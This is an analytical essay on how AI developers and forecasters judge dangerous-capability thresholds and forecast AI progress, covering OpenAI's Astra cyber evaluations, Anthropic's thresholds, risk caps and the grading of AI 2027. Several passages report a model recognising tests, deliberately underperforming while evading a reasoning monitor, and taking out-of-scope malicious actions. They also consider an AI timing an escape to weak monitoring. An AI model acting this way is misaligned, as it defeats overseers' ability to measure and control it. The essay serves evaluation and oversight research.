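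On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra was at the Critical level. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and a few days of internal evaluations. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it declared that Astra met the threshold.

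In August, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and put all agentic uses of the model under monitoring. It did this when it thought a crossing was plausible, 25 days before it was sure. To represent this, a modeller should make the rule take effect as soon as the developer thinks a crossing is plausible.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The security company Irregular ran the tests in the last three rows.

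| Test | Task | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench, four attempts | Work out how a program functions without its source code | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Sandbox Bench | Exploit flaws in software like that in OpenAI's internal systems | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| FrontierCyber, "Elite" challenges | The same, at the top difficulty | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
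| CyScenarioBench | Carry out long attacks | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

No score on these tests corresponds to the Critical level, because the threshold concerns hardened systems in the real world. The most direct evidence came from two trials in which OpenAI's experts supervised Astra but gave it no ideas. In one, Astra broke into a widely used browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that the version it attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack, which took another 12 hours. In the other, Astra started with an ordinary user's account on a hardened operating system and gained full control in at most 12 hours.

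These trials are convincing evidence about one browser and one operating system. The threshold requires success on "many" systems but doesn't specify how many, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The results may differ because OpenAI let Astra use the web and up to 64 subagents, while Irregular tested it without internet access. OpenAI and Irregular may also have defined "hardened" differently. OpenAI therefore had to judge whether success on two difficult targets implied success on many. Its conclusion seems reasonable, but another assessor could have concluded from the same evidence that the threshold had not yet been crossed.

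### Showing a capability and ruling it out

One working attack proves that a model has a capability, but failed attempts only make the capability less likely, because a better prompt, better tools or more time might have worked. The size of the drop depends on how often the test detects the capability when a model has it.

Suppose assessors think there is a 20 percent chance that a model has a dangerous capability. Their test detects it in 90 percent of the models that have it and gives a false alarm for 10 percent of those that don't. Among 1,000 such models, 200 have the capability, and the test misses 20 of them. It clears 720 of the other 800. A model that tests negative therefore has a 20 in 740 chance, or 2.7 percent, of having the capability. If the test detects only half of the models that have the capability, the chance is 100 in 820, or 12 percent.

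| Cases detected | False alarms | Chance of the capability after a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 69% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 10% | 56% | 12% |
| 50% | 1% | 93% | 11% |

Reducing false alarms makes a positive result much more convincing but has little effect on how convincing a negative result is. A working attack is strong evidence because false alarms are rare, though they do occur. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known browser flaws into attacks, but in one task it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and used another that it remembered from training. OpenAI then built a version from flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

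To rule a capability out, assessors need a test with a high detection rate, but they seldom know a test's detection rate. Repeating the test helps only if the misses are independent. If three independent tests each detect half of the cases, three negative results would lower a 20 percent chance that the model has the capability to about 4 percent. If all three tests miss for the same reason, for example because the model recognises tests and holds back, the chance stays at 12 percent, the level after the first negative result.

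If there is a 12 percent chance that the model is dangerous, treating it as dangerous is worthwhile when missing a real danger would be more than about 7 times as bad as using unnecessary safeguards. At 2.7 percent, it would have to be more than about 36 times as bad. Developers have sometimes chosen caution. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 explains that the company released the model with ASL-3 safeguards because it could not rule out that the model gave the kind of help with weapons that those safeguards are meant to prevent.

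### Anthropic's chemical and biological thresholds

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers help with making known weapons, and CB-2 covers help with making novel ones. In July 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2 capabilities.

A month earlier, Anthropic had reached the same result for the more capable Claude Mythos 5 but called the CB-2 finding "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. OpenAI was uncertain about Astra and treated it as if it might have crossed the threshold, while Anthropic judged Mythos 5 to be below the threshold despite its own uncertainty. A modeller who codes both decisions as "threshold not yet declared" would miss this difference in the standard of proof.

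Anthropic had also reworded CB-2 shortly before. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the older text focused on assistance to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Under the new text, a model crosses the threshold only if it could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic described the change as a clarification. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, objects that the new threshold is strictly harder to reach and assumes that scarce expertise is the only obstacle that matters.

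He is right about the direction of the change, because a model that makes an expert team much faster without replacing its leading specialist could meet the old description but not the new one. Anthropic's account of Mythos 5 comes close to describing such a model. "CB-2 not reached" may therefore mean different things in documents from before and after the change, so a modeller can't assume the findings are comparable.

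Anthropic made the CB-2 judgement itself, using automated tests and human-run evaluations. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on the later Claude Mythos 5.1, emphasises how much the finding depends on the human-run evaluations. The newest automated CB-2 test it identified dated from May 2026.

OpenAI uses numerical cut-offs in its tests for the equivalent biological level, but these are also judgements. It set provisional cut-offs for the three newest of its four tests partly by surveying 14 outside experts, and it concedes that setting them is difficult. Astra fell short on all four tests. It came closest on a test of predicting how well variants of a virus used in gene therapy assemble, scoring 0.528 against a cut-off of 0.6. It would have passed that test if the cut-off had been 0.5. Even if everyone agreed on the cut-off, it would still be unclear whether skill at this task is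 a good proxy for the ability to design a weapon.

### Why tests miss

Many tests, including METR's time-horizon tasks, are now too easy for the strongest models. OpenAI has retired two older cyber tests for this reason and may retire two of the four it uses for the High biological level. *Section 2*, a summary of Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model saturated many concrete tests and that the conclusion that catastrophic risk is low involved judgement calls. Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has put less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on overall risk assessments. That month, Mowshowitz warned in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic's process was breaking down, although he agreed with its decision about that model.

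Testers may also fail to elicit everything a model can do. On 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63 percent, below the experts' 80 percent. But it had refused to answer many of them, and when OpenAI counted refusals as correct, the score rose to 90 percent. Whether Astra scored above the experts therefore depends on how the tester counts refusals. Time limits have a similar effect, since a browser trial that ended after 24 hours would have counted as a failure.

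Another difficulty is that models recognise tests. In a 2025 training experiment by Apollo Research and OpenAI, the rate at which a model's written reasoning mentioned a test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent. In Apollo's 2026 tests of Astra, the rate was 41.1 percent at a high reasoning setting and 50.6 percent at the maximum. GPT-5.5's rate at the high setting was 27.7 percent. The 2025 and 2026 figures come from different tests, so they don't establish a trend. They also include only cases in which the model wrote down its suspicion.

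Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction. More realistic tests reduce, but don't remove, the problem of a model suspecting that it is being evaluated. When OpenAI replayed real coding tasks from its own staff, Astra's reasoning referred to a possible evaluation in 9.6 percent of cases, compared with 0.76 percent in the original conversations.

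A model that recognises a capability test can also spoil it by deliberately doing badly. OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11 percent of its deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment does not show how often it would underperform unprompted. But OpenAI admits that it would probably be unable to catch such behaviour reliably, which weakens every test result suggesting that a model of this kind lacks a dangerous capability.

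Even an honest negative result may apply only to the situation tested. OpenAI gave Astra very difficult hacking problems and planted an easier, forbidden target nearby. Astra never attacked it, so an assessor with only this result would have started from an observed rate of zero. The UK's AI Security Institute then ran a simulated hacking test that appeared to have internet access by accident. Astra took malicious actions outside the test's scope in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly forbade it. Astra often suspected it was in a simulation, so real attacks might be rarer.

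### Anthropic's test of research speed

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a sustained twofold acceleration of its own research, caused by AI. In July, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 did not cross this threshold and was "not close to substituting for" its researchers and engineers.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside review of an earlier decision, covers Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. It found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before AI fully automates research. METR also found that a staff survey Anthropic cited as evidence provided little information about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's own research had found that people answer such questions inaccurately.

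In September Anthropic published a different measure, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that at AL4 the AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. It worked at AL3 ("collaborates") or above in more than 90 percent of the research and development, and at AL5 in none of it.

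IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic built the index. The company collected about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, and grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation level, so the rater was a version of the system being assessed. Anthropic could test for bias by having people rate a random sample of the tasks without seeing Claude's ratings.

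Even perfectly accurate ratings wouldn't establish whether research had become twice as fast. Suppose the percentages are shares of working time, with 26 percent led by Claude, 64 percent collaborative and 10 percent unaffected. If the led work goes 5 times as fast and the collaborative work 1.5 times as fast, staff work 1.7 times as fast overall. If the collaborative work instead goes twice as fast, the overall figure is 2.1. The same index can therefore correspond to a speedup below or above the threshold. Limited compute would also make the gain in research progress smaller than the gain in staff output. A jump from 1 to 26 percent can also exaggerate the change, because a small improvement may move many tasks from AL3 to AL4 at once.

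A direct estimate of speed could also leave the decision open. Suppose assessors find that research is progressing twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 3 times, and attribute 80 percent of the extra speed to AI. By that estimate, AI has made research 1.8 times as fast, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 2.6. If the assessors had to decide whether the threshold has more likely than not been crossed, they would probably say no, but under the standard that OpenAI applied to Astra in August, they would say that a crossing can't be ruled out.

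### Certifying a cap of 1 percent a month

The AI Futures Project proposes capping each company's average existential risk at about 1 percent a month, so assessors would have to estimate a probability instead of answering yes or no. The project compares this cap with American aviation rules, which allow at most a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. One percent a month is about 1 in 73,000 an hour, roughly 14,000 times the aviation limit.

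An assessor can't verify even this looser limit from a clean record. If the true risk were 1 percent a month, a company would still have a 5 percent chance of going 298 months without a catastrophe. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the risk was below the limit would therefore take almost 25 years without a catastrophe. The company would also have to keep the same systems throughout, because a record from last year's models is weak evidence about a more capable successor.

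Nuclear engineers estimate the risk of rare accidents by breaking them into events that are common enough to count. Suppose a plant loses outside power once in 20 years, and each of its two backup generators fails once in 100 starts. If the generators fail independently, the plant's chance of losing all power each year is 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 5 in a million. Engineers can estimate the generator failure rate from thousands of test starts, but the assumption of independence matters more. If one generator failure in 20 has a cause that disables both, such as a flood, the risk is about six times as high.

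An assessor could break an AI takeover into similar steps: an AI attempts something dangerous, the monitors miss it, staff fail to contain it, and the damage becomes irreversible. Developers have some data on the early steps but none on the last. In OpenAI's replay of 54,218 coding tasks, the monitor flagged serious misbehaviour by Astra 34 times. Raj reports that Anthropic's real-time monitor checked more than a billion agent decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000. These figures cover only what the monitors caught, so the assessor would still need the number they missed.

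The assumption of independence is also harder to defend for AI than for generators, because an AI trying to escape control could wait until the monitors were weakest. If the monitor is a similar model, the two may also share blind spots.

Better access would help assessors get the missing numbers. Anthropic's monitoring flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and a person reviews about 50 of them. An assessor could read a random 300 of the flagged transcripts that no person reviews. If none contained a serious problem, the true rate could still be as high as 1 percent, or about 1,000 transcripts a week. Unflagged activity would need its own sample. Assessors would also need unreleased models, versions without refusal training, the models' full reasoning and enough time. Apollo had three days with Astra and could see its reasoning for two of them. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic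 says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to its employees'.

Assessors with employee-level access would still have to decide which event the cap covers. The AI Futures Project considers early signs of takeover, such as a chief executive who can no longer switch off the company's data centre, and late ones, such as a billion deaths. Governments might be powerless by the time of a late sign, but people may find it harder to agree on an early one. Assessors would also have to judge how good the plans are for situations that haven't happened, such as a training run that produces a much more capable model than expected, and whether managers would follow them.

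Competent assessors could still disagree widely. Suppose three of them estimate the monthly risk at 0.1, 0.5 and 5 percent. The plain average is 1.9 percent, so the company exceeds the cap. If the government gives the most worried assessor a weight of 10 percent and the others 45 percent each, the average is 0.8 percent and the company complies. Compliance therefore depends on the weights, and there is no accident record to show which assessor deserves more weight.

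A regulator could set enforceable limits on the parts of the risk that assessors can test, such as how often monitors miss staged sabotage and how quickly staff can shut down a compromised model. It can't certify the overall probability of 1 percent the way an engineer certifies a generator, but that probability could guide how strict the limits should be, with each assessor's estimate and reasoning on record.

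## Fitting, simplifying and scoring the models

A forecaster may be unsure about nearly every parameter in a model. Monte Carlo simulation shows how that uncertainty affects the result by running the model many times, each time drawing a value for each parameter from a range. If a forecaster sorts 1,000 runs by the date each reached a milestone, the 100th earliest date is the 10th percentile and the 500th is roughly the median.

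More runs reduce the noise from random drawing but don't correct an input range that the modeller guessed badly. With 1,000 runs, a result that should be 50 percent will usually come out between 47 and 53 percent, and with 100,000 it will usually be within about 0.3 points of 50.

### Correlated parameters and missing mechanisms

The result also depends on whether the computer draws the parameters independently. Suppose an Automated Coder is equally likely to take 2 or 6 years to develop, and the takeoff period after it is equally likely to last 1 or 5 years. If the two are independent, the total is 3 years in a quarter of runs, 7 in half and 11 in the remaining quarter. If the same factors make both stages fast or both slow, the total is 3 years in half the runs and 11 in the other half. The average is 7 years in both cases, but linking the stages doubles the chance of the 3-year outcome.

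The AI Futures Project's model assumes a correlation between how quickly AI improves at coding and how quickly it improves at research taste. In the December 2025 version, 35 percent of the runs that reached a superhuman coder in 2027 had a feedback loop stronger than in the median AI 2027 forecast, compared with 17 percent of all runs. Kokotajlo isn't sure that early superhuman coders and fast takeoffs are correlated, because companies will have accumulated far more compute if the milestone comes late, which could make the takeoff extremely fast.

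A simulation that draws new parameters for each run keeps the same equations, so its results don't reflect uncertainty about which equations to use, however widely the parameters vary. A METR (2026) note on how AI affects researchers' productivity shows how much the choice of equation can matter. In one example, researchers spend half their time coding and AI makes them eight times as productive at it. Under the Cobb-Douglas formula, in which more code can partly make up for a shortage of other work, their research output rises by a factor of √8, or 2.83. If every project instead needs code and other work in fixed proportions, the factor is 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 8), or 1.78.

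A model can also lack a whole mechanism. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Model left out the time needed to train a new AI system with software improvements before they take effect. When Lifland and colleagues added that training time, very fast takeoffs became less likely. They now also use a weighted combination of three methods to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive, which allows for some uncertainty about the model's structure, but only across methods that someone has already built.

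### Why the forecasters adjust their own results

Forecasters can adjust a model's result by hand to account for what they know it leaves out. The table compares the December 2025 model's result under Lifland's parameters with the forecast he gave after considering everything else.

| Quantity | Model output | Lifland's considered forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder, median | Late 2030 | Mid 2032 |
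| Automated Coder, 90th percentile | 2062 | 2085 |
| Automated Coder to superintelligence, median | 5 years | 2 years |
| Chance that this takes under one year | 26% | 30% |
| Chance that this takes under three years | 43% | 60% |

Lifland moved the arrival of the Automated Coder later and shortened the period after it. He shortened that period because the model omits chip production and the wider economy, and because he expects companies with vast amounts of AI labour to move into research that needs less compute. He thinks unknown mistakes in the model would probably make the takeoff slower, but he gave the other two reasons more weight.

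Kokotajlo kept his median but widened the range on both sides, giving a 9 percent chance of AGI by the end of 2026 and a 6 percent chance of none by 2050. His intuition favoured earlier dates, but he partly trusted the model over it. He also had private information pointing to earlier dates, which readers couldn't assess.

Halstead's adjustment in August is easier to reproduce. For each simulated takeoff, he drew a maximum length of two years, five years, ten years or no limit, with equal probability. An eight-year takeoff therefore shrank to two years in a quarter of cases and to five in another quarter, and stayed at eight in the rest. He also applied a six-month minimum with 25 percent probability, to allow for delays that nobody had included. The limits are guesses, but another forecaster can replace them and rerun the calculation.

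These adjustments seem reasonable, given the known omissions. They also make the model harder to test, because if superintelligence arrives two years after the Automated Coder, that will support Lifland's judgement more than it supports his equations.

### METR's eight-parameter model

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and few readers can tell which of them produce its result. In February 2026 Thomas Kwa of METR published a version with eight, which he built and wrote up in about 15 hours. It has two equations. The first gives the growth of software efficiency, S:

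Growth rate of S = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(−β)

L is human labour, C is compute and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. α (alpha) and ζ (zeta) set the returns to labour and compute, and β, as before, measures how much harder ideas become to find. Staff work only on the tasks that AI can't do. When AI does half the tasks, each remaining task gets twice as much human labour as it would without AI, and when AI does 99 percent, each gets 100 times as much.

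The second equation gives the automated share:

f = σ(v × ln(C × S ÷ E))

σ is again the logistic function, E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how quickly automation follows from further progress. The share approaches 100 percent but never reaches it.

Automation has a small direct effect in the first equation. With α at 0.2, which is within Kwa's range, going from 50 to 99 percent automation multiplies labour per remaining task by 50 but research output by only 2.2. With ζ at 0.7, compute growing 2.6-fold a year nearly doubles research output every year. Most of the growth in this model therefore comes from compute, so a chip shortage would make its predicted dates much later.

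Kwa assumes that compute keeps growing at this rate until 2029 and more slowly afterwards. Staff numbers double every year until 2029 and then grow 10 percent a year. He assumes AI can do 25 to 50 percent of research tasks in January 2026. The median date for more than 99 percent automation is late 2032, although his list of observations gives mid-2032. By 2035, research output is typically 300 to 3,000 times its starting level.

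| Modelling choice | AI Futures Model, December 2025 | METR's version | Effect of METR's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can extra work on one task make up for too little on another? | Slightly | No | Later dates |
| Can AI do every coding task? | Yes | No, it only gets close | Later dates |
| Can the time horizon grow faster than exponentially? | Yes | Not used | Later dates |
| Does AI's research taste have its own equation? | Yes | No | Later dates |
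| Does a shortage of labour or compute put a ceiling on research? | Yes | No | Earlier dates |

The last row comes from Kwa's use of the Cobb-Douglas formula. Lifland objects that the formula allows infinite progress if compute is infinite and labour stays fixed. Kwa finds this less implausible than Lifland does. He also argues that the objection matters little here, because the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold during the period he models.

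The model has no equation for research taste, so it can't forecast how fast AI would improve after it had replaced the researchers. Kwa uses the model only for the time until that point.

### Which parameters move the date

Kwa uses a sensitivity analysis to find which parameter guesses most affect the median date. He fixes one parameter at a time, draws the others at random and records the median. β and 1/v (which he calls automation slowness) change it much more than the other parameters do.

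If research output stays the same, each tenfold rise in S halves the growth rate when β is 0.3 and cuts it by 90 percent when β is 1. Going from 50 to 99 percent automation takes about 1,000 times as much effective compute at Kwa's lowest value for automation slowness, 1.5, and about 240 million times as much at his highest, 4.2. If effective compute kept growing 13-fold a year, the transition would take 2.7 years at the lowest value and 7.5 years at the highest.

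These results correspond to the two uncertainties that Kwa singles out: how to measure algorithmic progress, and how effective compute translates into the share of real tasks that AI can do. How research output divides between labour and compute has little effect on the date, because both are growing quickly.

Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will put superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress hits a wall or somebody deliberately slows it. His analysis supports only a weaker claim. Automation slowness above 3.6 is enough by itself to move the median to 2036. Kwa draws this parameter from a triangular distribution, and if the peak is in the middle of the range, about a tenth of draws are above 3.6. His other exceptions are also broad, since he counts a slowdown in compute and staff around 2030, combined with a lack of new methods, as hitting a wall.

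Changing one parameter at a time also has limits. It misses combined effects: high values of β and automation slowness together delay the date more than either does alone. The results also apply only to the model tested. Time horizon growth has no role in Kwa's version but matters greatly in the AI Futures Model. When Kokotajlo replaced accelerating growth with steady growth in December 2025 and kept his other parameters, the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder moved five years later, to 2034. With a faster steady rate, at which the time horizon doubled about every four months, the prediction was 2030.

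### When two models agree

The two models give similar dates. As of December 2025, the AI Futures Model's median run with Lifland's parameters reached a superhuman coder in December 2031, about a year before METR's version passes 99 percent automation. Kwa takes this as a sign that the larger model's conclusions still hold when it is simplified.

This suggests that the date doesn't come from an obscure interaction among 33 parameters. It is much weaker evidence that the date is right, because Kwa took the form of his equations from the AI Futures Model and similar work, and chose his parameters by consulting other forecasts and asking around. His compute path after 2030 also approximates the AI Futures Project's, so if that path is too high, both models will give dates that are too early.

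A second model is more useful the more independent its errors are of the first's. Suppose each model is typically wrong by three years. If their errors are independent, the average of the two would typically be wrong by about 2.1 years. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average would still be wrong by about 2.8 years, so adding the second model would improve the estimate by almost nothing.

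Shared inputs have misled forecasters before. A reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes the blogger Scott Alexander's retrospective on Cotra's and Davidson's models. Both models were close on company spending and the price of computing, but they used a rate of algorithmic progress of about 30 percent a year when the actual rate was about 200 percent. Over five years, the first rate multiplies software efficiency by 3.7 and the second by 243. Cotra had relied mainly on one paper about image recognition, where researchers had already made the easy improvements. Because both models contained the same error, comparing them could not have revealed it.

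Comparing a model with past data would be a better check, but Kwa doubts that his model can be tested this way. AI did little of the research before 2025, so earlier data can't show whether the equations describe AI's effects correctly.

### Grading AI 2027

Forecasters can also compare their predictions with what happens. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the scenario's figures for 2025 and gave each one a pace. For example, if the scenario reached a value after six months but it actually took nine, the pace would be 67 percent.

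| Measure | AI 2027 | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | By October 2025 |
| Leading American company's advantage over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

Overall, they put progress on the quantitative measures at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. Seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, so they grouped the predictions into categories and combined the category results. This gave 58 to 66 percent, depending on the method. Treating all 15 predictions equally gave a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84. Grouping them is sensible, since seven predictions about compute aren't seven separate tests of a scenario about capability, but it changes the result from a small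 delay to a moderate one.

The same measure can get two grades, depending on which version of the forecast it is compared with. METR's 80 percent time horizon was growing at 104 percent of the pace in a typical model run that matched AI 2027's dates, but at only 66 percent of the pace in the graph the team originally published, which contained an error.

In August, Lifland and colleagues raised the overall estimate to between 70 and 90 percent and used 75 percent in their calculations. Part of the increase may come from a change in method, because they dropped the benchmark predictions from mid-2025, which included the disappointing SWE-bench result, and the compute predictions from late 2025. The increase from 65 to 75 percent is therefore poor evidence that progress sped up between the two gradings.

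To turn a pace into a date, the team stretches the scenario's calendar. AI 2027 has about 21 months between its publication in April 2025 and full coding automation, so:

Months from April 2025 = 21 ÷ pace

| Pace | Where it comes from | Date of coding automation |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | Lowest category result, February | April 2028 |
| 65% | Headline figure, February | December 2027 |
| 75% | Figure used in August | August 2027 |
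| 84% | Median of individual predictions, February | May 2027 |
| 90% | Top of the August range | March 2027 |

This assumes that every part of the story slows by the same proportion. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in compute and staff to slow, so they moved their estimate of the takeoff from between late 2027 and mid-2029 to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The grade applies to the story, and only loosely to the forecasting models published with it. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland explains that the team rarely changed the story's dates to match the timelines and takeoff forecasts, because rewriting the dates would have taken too much work. The team used those forecasts mainly to explain its reasoning.

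A detailed story will also get many details wrong. Lifland recalls giving the AI's specific goals in the story a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 percent. He adds that always choosing the most likely event would make a story too calm. If something extraordinary has a 3 percent chance each month, the best guess for any one month is that it won't happen, but the chance of at least one such event over two years is 52 percent.

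### Variables that could not be graded

The 65 percent figure does not include security or alignment. In their February review, Lifland and Kokotajlo commented on the alignment passages but did not assign them a pace. They said the description of how companies train models to follow written rules was accurate, but admitted that it was already true when they published it. They also noted that xAI's chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler" in 2025 was a possible exception to their prediction that bizarre incidents would become milder. They were unsure how fully to count it, because users had partly prompted the behaviour.

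Another reader points out, in a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, that "aligned" is a claim, not a measurement. The scenario gives no scale for alignment, so a company can't show that a model has reached 65 percent of the predicted level.

The August review compared real companies' security with that of OpenBrain, which reaches SL3 by mid-2026 in AI 2027. Lifland and colleagues thought that real companies hadn't reached SL3, because Anthropic and OpenAI were not yet secure against their own AI agents. However, RAND's classes of attacker don't clearly include such agents, and the reviewers allowed that the companies might protect model weights better. The rating is a yes-or-no judgement under a disputed definition, so it can't be converted into a pace of progress.

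Some variables have a clear unit but too little public data. For this reason, the team left out the compute of the largest Chinese company. The team was also very uncertain about the largest training run because companies disclose so little.

The missing grades matter because the second half of AI 2027 depends on security and alignment. China steals a model because security is too weak, and the company loses control of its AI because the AI is misaligned. Accurate revenue predictions are not evidence that either event will happen. In the scenario, China's government also merges the country's AI projects, but the team had seen no sign of this by August 2026, so that prediction looks wrong.

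### How other forecasters did

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, a joint review with the AI Futures Project and the AI Digest, examines a survey of forecasts for 2025. Respondents expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to be 88 percent by the end of the year, but it was 81 percent. They underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about a factor of two. Lifland and Kokotajlo compare some of the survey answers with AI 2027.

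The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and experienced forecasters, finds that its median expert appears to underestimate progress on benchmarks. This is a reason to doubt cautious expert forecasts of future scores. It is weaker evidence that the same experts are wrong about the economy or loss of control, since an AI can do very well on a benchmark and still be of limited use at work.

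Scoring can be difficult even for a forecaster who tries to be precise. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews one forecaster's predictions from mid-January and reports that the forecast for METR's time horizon already looked too conservative by early March. Another prediction, that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal, also seemed to have failed, but the result was more ambiguous on a closer look.

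Forecasts of a single distant event are even harder to score. In December 2025, Lifland's 80 percent range for the arrival of the Automated Coder ran from mid-2027 to 2085. Almost any date would be compatible with that range, so testing his calibration would require many forecasts about different events.

### What early scores say about later events

AI 2027 describes steady AI progress that moderately speeds up research until the end of 2026, followed by an intelligence explosion in 2027, set off by automated research. Grading its predictions for 2025 and early 2026 mostly tests the account of steady progress, and people who doubt the explosion may have made similar predictions for that period.

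Suppose a reader thinks an explosion and continued steady growth are equally likely. If the early results had a 60 percent chance of occurring under the first view and 50 percent under the second, those results should raise the reader's probability of an explosion only from 50 to about 55 percent. A larger change would require evidence that is much more likely under one view than the other, such as measurements of how much AI speeds up research.

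That quantity had one of the lowest grades in August, partly because the team had lowered its estimate of the speed-up at the start of the scenario. A lower starting point counts as slow progress even if the speed-up has since grown as fast as predicted.
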